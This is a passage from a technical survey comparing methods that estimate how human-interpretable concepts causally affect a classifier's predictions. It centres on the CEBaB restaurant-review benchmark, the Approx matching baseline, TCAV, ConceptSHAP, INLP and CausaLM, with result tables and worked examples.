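|---|---|---|---|---|---|
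| Bars | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Rooms | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Rooms | 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Rooms | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

ConExp is too high in every row because, for an accurate classifier, it mostly measures the composition of the data. Suppose f recognises every bar's orientation and ignores its colour, so the true effect of colour is zero. With equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars and a 60% to 40% split, 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars are horizontal, so ConExp is 0.20. With a 99% to 1% split, it would be 0.98.

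The decoder estimate is much closer, but the encoder–decoder estimate often falls far short. This may be because the encoder–decoder estimate compares a real image with a generated one, so the autoencoder distorts only one of them. The decoder estimate compares two generated images, so distortions they share can cancel. Reber and colleagues' double rewrites rely on the same idea.

Results were similar on coloured handwritten digits, where the decoder estimate was within 0.003 of the true effect at every level of confounding, while ConExp was 1.6 to 2.1 times too high. No exact counterfactual exists for photographs of celebrities, so Goyal and colleagues used StarGAN, another image generator, as the reference for the effect of blonde hair on a gender classifier. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men were blonde, the StarGAN reference was 0.52, the decoder estimate 0.59 and ConExp 0.75. This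 is weaker evidence, because two generators trained on confounded photographs could produce the same error.

They also proposed two checks for cases without a reference. The estimated effect should be large when the concept is the class itself and near zero when the concept is a random label. On the digits, the estimates were 0.152 out of a possible 0.2 for the class and 0.003 for the random label. An autoencoder that fails either check is unreliable, but passing both does not prove that it has separated the concept from its confounders.

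### Why the first estimators did not use matching

Goyal and colleagues set standard adjustment aside because they doubted that anyone could list all the confounders in a natural photograph. They also could not hold the pixels fixed, since the pixels are effects of the concept.

This objection is weak for their own controlled images, where whether a bar is red depends only on its orientation, which is the class label. Comparing red and green bars of the same orientation, which is exact matching, would therefore have removed the confounding without an image generator. They did not include matching as a baseline, so their results show only that the autoencoder beats an unadjusted comparison.

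Feder and colleagues ruled out generated edits to text, and also human edits, because editing a large data set by hand costs too much. They did not list searching for a real text with the right properties as an option. That search would have required labels for every relevant concept, whereas some methods that work on internal representations need only examples of one concept.

### TCAV: a slope along a concept direction

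Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", an analyst collects striped images and random ones, sometimes as few as 30 pictures of a concept. She runs them through f and records the activations φ(x), the numbers in one of its internal layers. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets, and the vector v perpendicular to its boundary points towards "striped". The sensitivity of class k to the concept is the slope of f's raw score for that class along v:

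S_k(x) = ∇h_k(φ(x)) · v

Here h_k computes the logit, the score for class k before f converts its scores to probabilities. The TCAV score is the share of images in class k for which this slope is positive.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on photographs that had captions, some of them wrong, written into the image. To measure how much each network relied on the picture, they removed the captions and checked the network's accuracy. TCAV scores followed this measure closely. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps, which highlight important pixels, correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

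On the coloured bars, however, TCAV gave colour a score of 0.76 at the 60% to 40% split and 1.0 at 90% to 10%, though the true effect was zero in both cases. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between colour and class. If most red bars are horizontal, a vector that separates red from green can also point partly towards "horizontal", which f does react to. Counting only signs also exaggerates small effects, because a slope of 0.001 on every image produces the same score of 1.0 as a slope of 10. Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and discarded concepts whose scores were not reliably different from 0.5. This test removes meaningless directions, but confounded ones can still pass it.

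### ConceptSHAP: shares of accuracy

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, asked how much of a classifier's accuracy a set of concepts can account for. They reduce each input to its scores on the concepts, train a small network to reconstruct f's activations from those scores, and run the rest of f on the reconstruction. The completeness of a set S is

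η(S) = (accuracy from concept scores − chance accuracy) / (accuracy of f − chance accuracy)

ConceptSHAP divides the completeness of the full set among its m concepts using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. A concept's share is its average contribution over all the orders in which the concepts could be added:

share of concept i = Σ_S [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] · [η(S with i) − η(S)]

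The sum runs over all sets S that exclude concept i. Suppose food alone has a completeness of 0.7, service alone 0.5, and both together 0.9. Food contributes 0.7 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.55. The share of service is 0.35.

These shares describe how useful a concept is for reproducing f's correct answers, which can differ from the concept's effect on f. In film reviews, Yeh and colleagues' method discovered four concepts. One consisted of harsh words such as "worst" and "awful" and had a share of 0.280, while another consisted of milder negative phrases and had a share of 0.306. Yet appending five of the harsh phrases to each review lowered f's average score from 0.516 to 0.103, while appending five of the milder ones lowered it only to 0.364. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the milder concept has the larger share because it detects weakly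 negative reviews that the harsh one misses.

### INLP: projecting a concept out

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, to remove unwanted information such as gender from a representation. It has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from φ(x).
2. Remove from φ(x) the direction w that this classifier uses.
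3. Repeat on the result until no linear classifier can predict the concept.

For a direction w of length 1, the removal in step 2 is the projection P = I − wwᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Comparing f's output before and after all the projections gives an estimated effect:

INLP effect(x) = h′(P φ(x)) − h(φ(x))

P now stands for the combined projection, h for the last part of f, and h′ for a version of h retrained on the projected representations.

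Running 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. INLP therefore prevents only linear classifiers from recovering a concept.

INLP can also remove too much. In a test on 393,423 short biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 linear classifiers to remove gender information from BERT's representations. This roughly halved the gap between men and women in how often the system recognised their professions, but overall accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. If the projection removes information about other concepts, the estimated effect includes the loss of that information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one well-chosen projection removes a concept about as well as INLP and leaves the rest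 of the representation more stable.

Ravfogel and colleagues removed properties from representations mainly to improve fairness. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) used removal to explain a language model's predictions. It neutralised a property, such as a word's part of speech, and measured how the predictions changed. The model often did not use properties that were easy to read from its representation.

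### CausaLM: removing one concept and keeping another

CausaLM, the method of Feder and colleagues, also removes a concept from a representation, but it tries to preserve a chosen confounder. They continue BERT's training with this objective, which training minimises:

loss = L_words + L_next + L_confounder − λ · L_concept

The first two terms are the losses for BERT's usual tasks, predicting hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another. The third is the error in predicting the confounder from the representation, so minimising it keeps information about the confounder in the representation. The last is the error in predicting the target concept. Its minus sign means that the encoder is trained to increase this error, while the part of the network that predicts the concept is trained to reduce it. The weight λ sets the strength of this adversarial training.

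Feder and colleagues then train a new classifier, f_cf, on the altered representation and compare it with f on the same texts:

CausaLM effect = average over x of Σ_k |f_cf(x)_k − f(x)_k|

The sum runs over the classes k. If f gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and f_cf gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the effect for that text is 0.6.

They tested the method on three concepts for which they could construct counterfactuals: adjectives, gender and race. For adjectives, they deleted every one from product and film reviews, turning "It's a lovely table" into "It's a table". For gender and race, they wrote 33,738 sentences about people's emotions from 42 templates and swapped names and pronouns, so that Sara became Dan. For each concept, they used one balanced version of the data and two in which the concept correlated more strongly with the correct label.

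| Concept | Correlation with the label | Reference effect | CausaLM | ConExp | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 0.056 | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.010 | – |
| Adjectives | 0.4 | 0.376 | 0.351 | 0.094 | – |
| Adjectives | 0.76 | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | – |
| Gender | 0.001 | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.313 |
| Gender | 0.074 | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.331 |
| Gender | 0.245 | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
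| Race | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.591 |
| Race | 0.069 | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.621 |
| Race | 0.242 | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.190 | 0.650 |

CausaLM's average error is 0.024 and its largest is 0.039. Its relative error is largest where the true effect is small. For race in the balanced data, its estimate is more than three times the reference. INLP's estimates are far too high throughout, and Feder and colleagues suggest this may be because it does not preserve information about the other concepts.

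ConExp is too low in seven of the nine rows, although it was always too high on Goyal and colleagues' images. Much of this reversal probably comes from how Feder and colleagues define the effect. For example, deleting the adjectives might lower the probability of "positive" from 0.9 to 0.7 for a favourable review and raise it from 0.1 to 0.3 for an unfavourable one. The reference takes absolute values for each review before averaging, which gives 0.4. ConExp averages first, so opposite changes cancel and it can be near zero, which would differ from the reference even without confounding. CausaLM and INLP take absolute values in the same order as the reference, so only their rows can be compared directly with it.

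Two further tests do not need counterfactuals. After the extra training, classifiers could predict gender and adjectives from the representation only slightly better than chance, while accuracy on the protected confounders fell by only 2 to 10 percentage points. For the topic of films, where no reference exists, the estimated effect in the balanced data ranged from 0.140 on electronics reviews to 0.207 on film reviews. Protecting a second confounder lowered the film-review estimate to 0.190, which suggests that a little confounding had remained.

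Feder and colleagues acknowledge that CausaLM can remove a concept but cannot switch its value. Their gender test compares a sentence about Sara with one about Dan, while CausaLM estimates the effect of removing gender from the representation. The two results agree closely in that test, which is encouraging, but they may not agree for other concepts.

### Putting the outputs on one scale

Of these methods, only ConExp originally estimated signed changes in f's probabilities for a particular change in a concept. In 2022, Abraham and colleagues adapted the others to compare the methods on restaurant reviews.

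| Method | Original output | 2022 adaptation | Changes it can tell apart | Control for confounders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConExp | difference between average probabilities | none needed | any pair of values | none |
| TCAV | share of inputs with a positive slope | slope for each class, squeezed to between −1 and 1 | none | none |
| ConceptSHAP | share of accuracy | share of each class probability | none | none |
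| INLP | representation without the concept | change in probabilities | removal only | none |
| CausaLM | average absolute change in probabilities | signed change for each input | removal only | one chosen confounder |

The adaptation of TCAV applies the hyperbolic tangent to each slope, which puts the values between −1 and 1, the same range as a difference between two probabilities. But the values are still based on slopes of logits, and unlike differences in probability, they need not sum to zero across the five possible star ratings.

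A greater difficulty is that the TCAV and ConceptSHAP estimates ignore the direction of the change. For both methods, Abraham and colleagues trained the concept vector to separate reviews that mention the service from reviews that do not, so reviews of rude and friendly waiters fall on the same side of the boundary. For a given review, each method returns the same estimate whether the service is changed to good, bad or unmentioned.

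INLP and CausaLM can represent the change from a rude waiter to no mention of the waiter, but not to a friendly waiter. Human edits that removed mentions of bad service raised BERT's predicted rating by an average of 0.89 stars, while edits that made the service good raised it by 1.42. Even a perfect estimate of the effect of removal would therefore be more than a third smaller than the effect of changing bad service to good.

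ConExp distinguishes these changes, but it returns the same estimate for every review with the same change in service, whatever the review says about the food.

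## The 2022 restaurant-review benchmark and its simple matching baseline

Putting the methods on one scale makes their estimates comparable, but ranking them by accuracy requires a reference effect, which cannot be calculated without the missing counterfactual review. Abraham and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write such reviews for their benchmark, CEBaB (Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark). The benchmark starts with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 American restaurants that diners posted on OpenTable in 2010. In early 2022, the crowdworkers edited these reviews, expanding the set to 15,089 texts.

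### How the crowdworkers built it

The work had three phases:

1. Editing: 183 workers received reviews, each with a goal for one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise). They had to make the concept good, make it bad, or remove any sign of what the guest thought of it, and leave everything else as it was.
2. Validation: five workers judged whether a text was positive or negative about a concept, or answered "can't tell", which the benchmark records as unknown. A label counts as the majority label if at least three of the five chose it.
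3. Rating: five workers gave each full text between one and five stars.

One original review reads "The food was average, but the service was terrible." Three of its five raters gave it two stars. A worker asked to make the review positive about the food changed "average" to "above average", and four of five raters gave the edited version three stars.

The majority label matched the worker's goal in 99% of the edits, and 88% of all texts have a majority star rating. Some edits changed a few words, and others replaced most of the review. The distance between an original and its edit, as a share of the longer text's characters, clusters around 28% and 77%.

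An edit pair is two texts that come from the same original and differ in the label of only one concept. One text can be the original itself, or both can be edits. "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter" and "Excellent decor, but rude waiter" both derive from the lobster review and differ only in whether the food is bad or unmentioned. The reference effect is the difference between f's outputs on the two texts.

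| Concept | Pairs: bad and good | Pairs: bad and unknown | Pairs: good and unknown | Human rating, bad to good | BERT's rating, bad to good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 898 | 1,316 | 1,291 | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | 851 | 857 | 938 | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | 947 | 585 | 472 | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | 1,145 | 208 | 260 | +0.72 | +0.75 |

The last two columns give average changes in stars. The four concepts have the same order of importance for BERT as for people, although service and ambiance affect BERT's ratings more than people's.

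The sample is narrow. Nearly half of the original reviews describe Italian restaurants, and slightly more than half came with a two-star rating. Abraham and colleagues did not try to cover cuisines or regions evenly, and they endorse the data only for research on sentiment analysis and for testing explanation methods. Toker and colleagues add that the reviews are short and simple and that the four concepts have no hierarchy, so a method that succeeds here may fail on a medical record or a CV.

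### Why the classifiers saw one text from each family

Abraham and colleagues split the data into training, development and test sets, keeping each original review in the same set as all its edits. If any text in such a group lacked a majority label, they put the whole group in the training set, so every development and test text has a majority label. The full training set has 11,728 texts. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026), which uses the benchmark, lists 1,673 development texts and 1,689 test texts.

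A classifier trained on all 11,728 texts could learn the effect of service by comparing descriptions of the same dinner with a rude waiter and with a friendly one, each with a star rating. Ordinary data never contain such direct comparisons. To get closer to the conditions in which people normally train and explain classifiers, Abraham and colleagues trained theirs on 1,755 texts, one from each training family. The explanation methods could not use the edited training pairs either.

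Information could still have leaked between the training and test sets, because the same worker could have edited texts in both, and a classifier might have picked up on workers' styles if they were recognisable. Abraham and colleagues therefore trained a network, RoBERTa, to recognise which of the five most prolific workers had written a text. It detected workers' styles, but only weakly. It was right 27% of the time, against 16% for random guessing, and with fifteen workers the figures were 11% and 7%.

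### The ICaCE error and its three distances

Let r be the reference effect for an edit pair and e a method's estimate of it. Both are lists of five numbers, one for each star rating. The ICaCE error is the average distance between them over the N test pairs:

ICaCE error = (1/N) · [Dist(r₁, e₁) + … + Dist(r_N, e_N)]

Abraham and colleagues report it for three distances. Here ‖r‖ is the length of r, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

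- L2 = ‖r − e‖, which depends on both the direction and the size of the effects.
- Cosine distance = 1 − (r · e) / (‖r‖ ‖e‖), which depends only on direction. It is 0 when the two effects point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite.
- Norm difference = | ‖r‖ − ‖e‖ |, which depends only on size.

In an invented example, making the waiter friendlier in the lobster review changes the classifier's predicted probabilities for one to five stars by −0.01, −0.06, −0.13, −0.20 and +0.40. The Euclidean length of this effect vector is 0.47. The table lists scores for four possible estimates of the effect.

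| Estimate | Values for one to five stars | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true effect | −0.005, −0.03, −0.065, −0.10, +0.20 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| No effect | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.47 | undefined | 0.47 |
| Four and five stars swapped | −0.01, −0.06, −0.13, +0.40, −0.20 | 0.85 | 1.63 | 0.00 |
| One and five stars swapped | +0.40, −0.06, −0.13, −0.20, −0.01 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.00 |

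The cosine distance does not penalize the first estimate for being half as large as it should be. The norm difference gives a perfect score to the last two estimates, although both assign the gain in probability to the wrong rating.

All three distances also ignore the order of the stars. The expected rating rises by 0.08 stars in the third estimate and falls by 0.96 in the fourth. The true change is a rise of 0.68, so the fourth estimate is much further off in expected rating. It still has the better L2 and cosine scores, because the distances treat four stars and one star as equally different from five.

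The distances are connected by an identity, which will help in reading the results:

L2² = (norm difference)² + 2 ‖r‖ ‖e‖ · (cosine distance)

### Approx: a random review with the right labels

Abraham and colleagues included a baseline that they expected better methods to beat. They called it Approx, for "approximate counterfactuals", and it works as follows:

1. Predict the labels of the input x for all four concepts, using classifiers trained for that purpose.
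2. Replace the label of the target concept with its new value, c′.
3. Draw at random one original review that has exactly the resulting four labels. Call it m.
4. Report f(m) − f(x).

For the lobster review, step 1 should give good food, good ambiance, bad service and unknown noise. Step 2 changes the service to good, and step 3 might return the review of the cosy place with great pizza. If f gave that review probabilities of 0.01, 0.03, 0.10, 0.36 and 0.50, the estimate would be −0.01, −0.05, −0.10, −0.14 and +0.30. Its L2 error would be 0.12 and its cosine distance almost zero.

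The baseline is exact matching on predicted labels with K = 1. It needs no access to f's weights, and the only models it trains are the concept classifiers, which can be reused to explain any number of models. TCAV, ConceptSHAP and INLP all need f's weights, and CausaLM trains a second version of f for each concept.

Step 3 can fail because some combinations of labels are rare. Gat and colleagues later ran the same baseline with half of the one-text-per-family training set as candidates. They point out that there may be no valid match, and Approx then gives no estimate.

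### The S-Learner with predicted labels

Abraham and colleagues also adapted the S-Learner. They use a logistic regression, g, to predict f's outputs from the concept labels, and they get a new review's labels from the same concept classifiers that Approx uses.

Wu and colleagues used the same set-up. They predicted the labels with a fine-tuned BERT and ran the regression with scikit-learn's default settings.

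Because the regression is logistic, the estimated effect of service can depend on the food even without an interaction term. Suppose there are two classes, positive and negative, and g computes a score that is 0 when both food and service are bad. Good food adds 2 to the score and good service adds 1. The logistic function turns scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 into probabilities of 0.50, 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 for the positive class. Good service therefore raises the probability by 0.23 when the food is bad, but by only 0.07 when the food is good.

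Still, the S-Learner gives any two reviews with the same predicted labels the same estimate for a given change. There are 81 combinations of labels and eight possible changes to each, so it can return at most 648 different estimates for a given f. ConExp, the plain difference between averages, can return only 24, one for each change in each concept. Approx has no such limit because it uses f's actual output on x and on a particular match.

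### Results for BERT with five star ratings

The main experiment tests explanations of a BERT model trained to choose among five star ratings. The table gives the ICaCE error on the test set, averaged over five training runs, with no standard deviation above 0.03. The random method uses the difference between two random lists of probabilities as its estimate.

| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
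|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | 0.81 | 0.61 | **0.44** |
| S-Learner | **0.74** | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| ConExp | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| INLP | 0.80 | **0.59** | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Approx is clearly best at estimating the size of an effect. On direction, INLP's average is 0.02 lower than Approx's, but INLP's standard deviation is 0.03, and Abraham and colleagues count the two methods as tied. On L2, the S-Learner is best by 0.06, and INLP, Approx, ConExp and TCAV are all within 0.02 of each other.

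TCAV and ConceptSHAP do no better than random numbers at estimating the direction of a concept's effect. ConceptSHAP still ranks third on the norm difference because its estimates are roughly the right size, even though they have the wrong direction. The norm difference alone would therefore make it look like a reasonable method.

A second experiment produced similar figures for Approx. Gat and colleagues reran the method on BERT with one match per review and got 0.81, 0.58 and 0.45, averaged over the 24 concept changes with equal weight.

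### Other classifiers

Abraham and colleagues repeated the comparison for RoBERTa, a network similar to BERT; GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI; and an LSTM, an older and weaker type of network. The last column of the table gives the lowest error among the five remaining methods, excluding the random one.

| Classifier | Distance | Approx | S-Learner | Best of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
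| RoBERTa | L2 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.84 (INLP) |
| RoBERTa | Cosine | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.58 (INLP) |
| RoBERTa | Norm difference | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.61 (ConceptSHAP) |
| GPT-2 | L2 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.68 (ConExp, TCAV) |
| GPT-2 | Cosine | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.67 (ConExp) |
| GPT-2 | Norm difference | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.46 (ConceptSHAP) |
| LSTM | L2 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.76 (CausaLM) |
| LSTM | Cosine | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.71 (ConExp) |
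| LSTM | Norm difference | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.54 (ConceptSHAP) |

The S-Learner has the lowest L2 error for all four classifiers. INLP's good cosine score does not extend to GPT-2, where it is 1.00, the same as for random numbers, or to the LSTM, where it is 0.74.

On the LSTM, Approx has an L2 error of 0.86, higher than every method except ConceptSHAP and the random one. It is also higher than the 0.76 that results from estimating no effect for any concept. That figure comes from CausaLM, whose L2 error and norm difference are both 0.76 and whose cosine distance is 1.00. According to the identity above, the first two can agree at that cosine distance only if the estimates are practically zero. The S-Learner, at 0.73, does only slightly better than CausaLM.

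For BERT, TCAV's scores imply that its estimates were also close to zero, so always reporting no effect would give an L2 score of roughly 0.8, about the same as Approx's 0.81. With five possible ratings, none of the methods in 2022 had a much better L2 score than that. An explanation that always reports zero is still useless because it cannot rank the concepts, and its norm difference for BERT would also be about 0.8, against 0.44 for Approx.

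### Two or three classes instead of five

The binary task counts one- and two-star reviews as negative and four- and five-star reviews as positive, and excludes three-star reviews. Approx has by far the lowest L2 error. Its error for BERT is 0.19, compared with 0.31 for both the S-Learner and TCAV. For the other three classifiers, its error is between 0.18 and 0.20, while no other method gets below 0.28. The norm differences are almost the same.

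On cosine distance, however, Approx comes third for all four classifiers, behind ConExp and the S-Learner. For BERT, Approx scores 0.75, ConExp 0.64 and the S-Learner 0.66. With two classes, the changes in the two probabilities are equal and opposite, so an estimate's cosine distance is 0 if its sign is right and 2 if it is wrong. Approx therefore had the wrong sign in about 37% of the pairs, and ConExp in 32%. Many of these mistakes probably concern tiny changes. BERT has a macro-F1 (an accuracy measure that gives both classes equal weight) of 0.97 out of 1 on the binary task, and a classifier that is nearly certain before and after an edit changes its output very little.

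There is also a ternary task, in which three stars form a neutral class. Counting the lowest average error to two decimal places as a win, Approx's record against the other methods is as follows:

| Distance | Five classes | Three classes | Two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | loses on all four classifiers | wins on BERT, loses on three | wins on all four |
| Cosine | ties on GPT-2 and LSTM, loses on two | ties on RoBERTa, loses on three | loses on all four |
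| Norm difference | wins on three, loses on GPT-2 by 0.01 | wins on three, ties on GPT-2 | wins on all four |

Over the 36 comparisons, Approx wins 15, ties 4 and loses 17. The S-Learner is best or joint best in 13, all with three or five classes. Approx never wins outright on direction, but it loses only once on size, and narrowly.

Later papers often simplify this result. Gat and colleagues write that Approx outperformed all seven of the other methods, which is true of the norm difference for BERT but not of L2 or cosine distance. Wu and colleagues used the best result for each classifier and distance as the score to beat, regardless of method. Toker and colleagues write, more carefully, that many popular methods often did no better than a naive matching baseline.

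## Why the matching baseline beat the attribution methods

Approx uses one random review with the right labels, yet it estimated the size of effects better than methods that inspect f's weights. Abraham and colleagues suggested that this is because Approx has more information about the change and because it has a closer connection to f. They did not explain why TCAV and ConceptSHAP scored poorly. Two other possible explanations are that the attribution methods answer different questions and that they fail to control for confounders. The published scores and some later reruns can be used to test all four explanations.

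### What each method knows about the change

Approx and the S-Learner receive the old and new values of the target concept and predicted labels for the other three concepts. ConExp receives only the two values. TCAV, ConceptSHAP, INLP and CausaLM receive no labels when they explain a review.

For BERT with five star ratings, the cosine distances mostly follow this order, from 0.61 for Approx to 1.11 for ConceptSHAP. INLP is the exception, with 0.59.

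INLP can do well because the old value often determines the direction of the effect. On average, both possible changes raise BERT's predicted rating if the review complains about the service, and lower it if the review praises the service. The new value is needed to determine the direction only when the review does not mention the service. About 30% of the changes start from such a review, counting every edit pair in both directions. For the other 70%, INLP can get the direction right from f's representation of the original text.

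TCAV gives the same estimate for a change and its reverse, because its concept vector puts rude and friendly waiters on the same side. The true effects of the two changes are opposites, so the estimate's cosine distances from them add up to 2 and average 1.00, which is TCAV's score.

Abraham and colleagues suggested that INLP might clearly beat Approx if it could use the missing information. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested a version that uses the new value. INLP deletes the part of f's representation that encodes the concept. Their version instead replaces it with the corresponding part from reviews that have the new value, and averages f's output over the results.

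They did the same with the projection from *LEACE* (2023), which removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict the concept while changing the representation as little as possible. The table shows their results for five star ratings, with the 2022 scores of Approx for comparison.

| Classifier | Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | INLP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
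| BERT | INLP with the new value | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| BERT | LEACE | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| BERT | LEACE with the new value | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| BERT | Approx | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| GPT-2 | INLP | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 | INLP with the new value | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 | Approx | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

On BERT, both methods beat Approx on L2 and cosine distance when given the new value, so missing information explains part of their earlier errors in direction. It explains less of their errors in size, where Approx is still far ahead. On GPT-2, giving them the new value barely improves the direction.

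### Running f on a real review

The reference effect and Approx's estimate are both differences between two outputs of f, so they are in the same units and can be equally large. The S-Learner and ConExp subtract averages, which are less extreme than f's outputs on single reviews.

Subtracting f's actual output on x also helps get the direction of the effect right. Suppose f gives all its probability to two stars for the original review and to four stars for the edited one. An estimator that uses only f(x) could treat all five ratings as equally likely after the edit. Its estimate would be −0.8 for two stars and +0.2 for each of the others, with a cosine distance of just 0.21 from the true effect. A match that f rates five stars instead of four would give a distance of 0.50. Both estimates correctly take probability away from two stars.

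This supports the suggestion by Abraham and colleagues that a close connection to f helps. They point out that INLP intervenes on the original model, while CausaLM trains a new one. But INLP's norm difference for BERT was 0.73 in 2022, so a close connection does not guarantee estimates of the right size. The altered representation must also differ from the original by as much as the counterfactual's representation would.

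*Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (Lemberger and Saillenfest, 2024) came closer to this. Its method keeps the part of BERT's representation from which a linear classifier cannot predict the concept, and uses a regression fitted to reviews with the new concept value to predict the other part. The classifier then runs on the two parts combined. With a linear five-star classifier, the norm difference was 0.41, against 0.49 for Approx. L2 was 0.71 against 0.81, but that lead is uncertain because the standard deviations between runs were 0.10 and 0.14. Approx was slightly better on cosine distance, at 0.83 against 0.87. Still, a method can apparently get the size of the effect right without a real review if it constructs a complete substitute for the counterfactual representation.

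### A slope, a share and a removal

TCAV measures a slope, the change in f's score per unit of distance along the concept vector. Suppose the score rises by 0.01 per unit, and reviews of rude and friendly waiters are 30 units apart. If the slope were constant, the effect would be 0.3, but TCAV would report 0.01 because it doesn't multiply the slope by the distance.

ConceptSHAP divides f's current prediction among the concepts. If a review has two stars partly because of bad service, service receives a positive share of the probability of two stars. Making the service good would lower that probability, so the share and the effect have opposite signs. This probably explains why ConceptSHAP's cosine distance is worse than random for BERT, at 1.11 with five classes and 1.20 with two. Reversing the sign of every estimate would change these scores to 0.89 and 0.80. The explanation does not apply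 to GPT-2 and the LSTM, where the scores are between 1.00 and 1.02.

INLP and CausaLM estimate the effect of removing a concept, but their estimates also depend on what else they remove. *LEACE* compares its projection with an older one, SAL, by using each to remove part-of-speech information from language models. SAL harmed the models' predictions much more, apparently because it also damaged other useful features. An experiment with SAL alone would therefore have overestimated the effect of part of speech. On the restaurant reviews, INLP and LEACE remove the same concepts from the same type of classifier, yet their cosine distances for BERT are 0.60 and 0.77.

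### Control for the other concepts

Approx is a form of exact matching, so it controls for the other concepts, apart from errors in the predicted labels. Abraham and colleagues, however, credit only the S-Learner and CausaLM with controlling for confounders.

The comparison between ConExp and the S-Learner is the best evidence that controlling for other concepts matters. Both work from averages of f's outputs, but only the S-Learner adjusts for the other concepts. For BERT, the S-Learner's L2 error is 0.74 with five classes and 0.31 with two, compared with 0.82 and 0.51 for ConExp. Some of this advantage may come from the S-Learner adapting its estimate to each review's labels.

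The average effects that Lemberger and Saillenfest estimated also look confounded. Their regression does not hold the other concepts fixed, and it estimates that changing service from bad to good adds 2.02 stars, compared with a reference of 1.36. It also overestimates the effects of food and ambiance but underestimates the effect of noise.

But not controlling for confounders does not explain how the attribution methods rank against each other. CausaLM controls for the most strongly correlated confounder and INLP controls for none, yet INLP has the lower (better) cosine distance for BERT, RoBERTa and the LSTM. CausaLM does better only for GPT-2, where its distance is 0.82 and INLP's is 1.00.

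### Why the S-Learner wins on L2 and loses on size

The S-Learner uses the same labels as Approx. With five classes, it has a lower L2 error than Approx for all four classifiers, but a worse norm difference for three of them. An invented example shows how this can happen.

Suppose the average effect of a change, among reviews with the same labels, has length 0.5. f's outputs on single reviews scatter around their averages with a total variance of 0.3. An original and its edit share much of their wording, so their scatter has a correlation of 0.3, while a random match is unrelated to either. The variance formulas for matching and regression then give these typical values:

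| | Squared length | Length | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference effect | 0.25 + 0.42 | 0.82 | – | – | – |
| Approx | 0.25 + 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| S-Learner | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.32 |

The pattern resembles BERT's, where the S-Learner leads on L2, Approx leads on size, and the two are close on direction. The S-Learner's estimate is too small because it averages away the differences between individual reviews. Approx keeps such differences, but they mostly come from the wrong review.

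Each reference comes from a single edit with its own chance features, so even a perfect estimate of the average effect would have too small a norm. The norm difference therefore favors estimates with some noise. Approx's lead on size partly reflects this, so it is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears.

More data does not remove the S-Learner's limits. When Wu and colleagues added human edits to its training data, its L2 error for BERT fell only from 0.74 to 0.73. In *MCCE*, Gao and Chen (2024) also found that the S-Learner had a lower L2 error than Approx on BERT (1.10 against 1.52) when one of the four concepts was hidden. Their scores are on a different scale from the 2022 scores, and their S-Learner subtracts f(x) itself.

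### Compared with predicting no effect

Judging by its scores, TCAV's estimates for BERT with five classes were close to zero. Its L2 error of 0.82 is therefore roughly the average length of the reference effects, which is the error a method would get by always reporting no effect.

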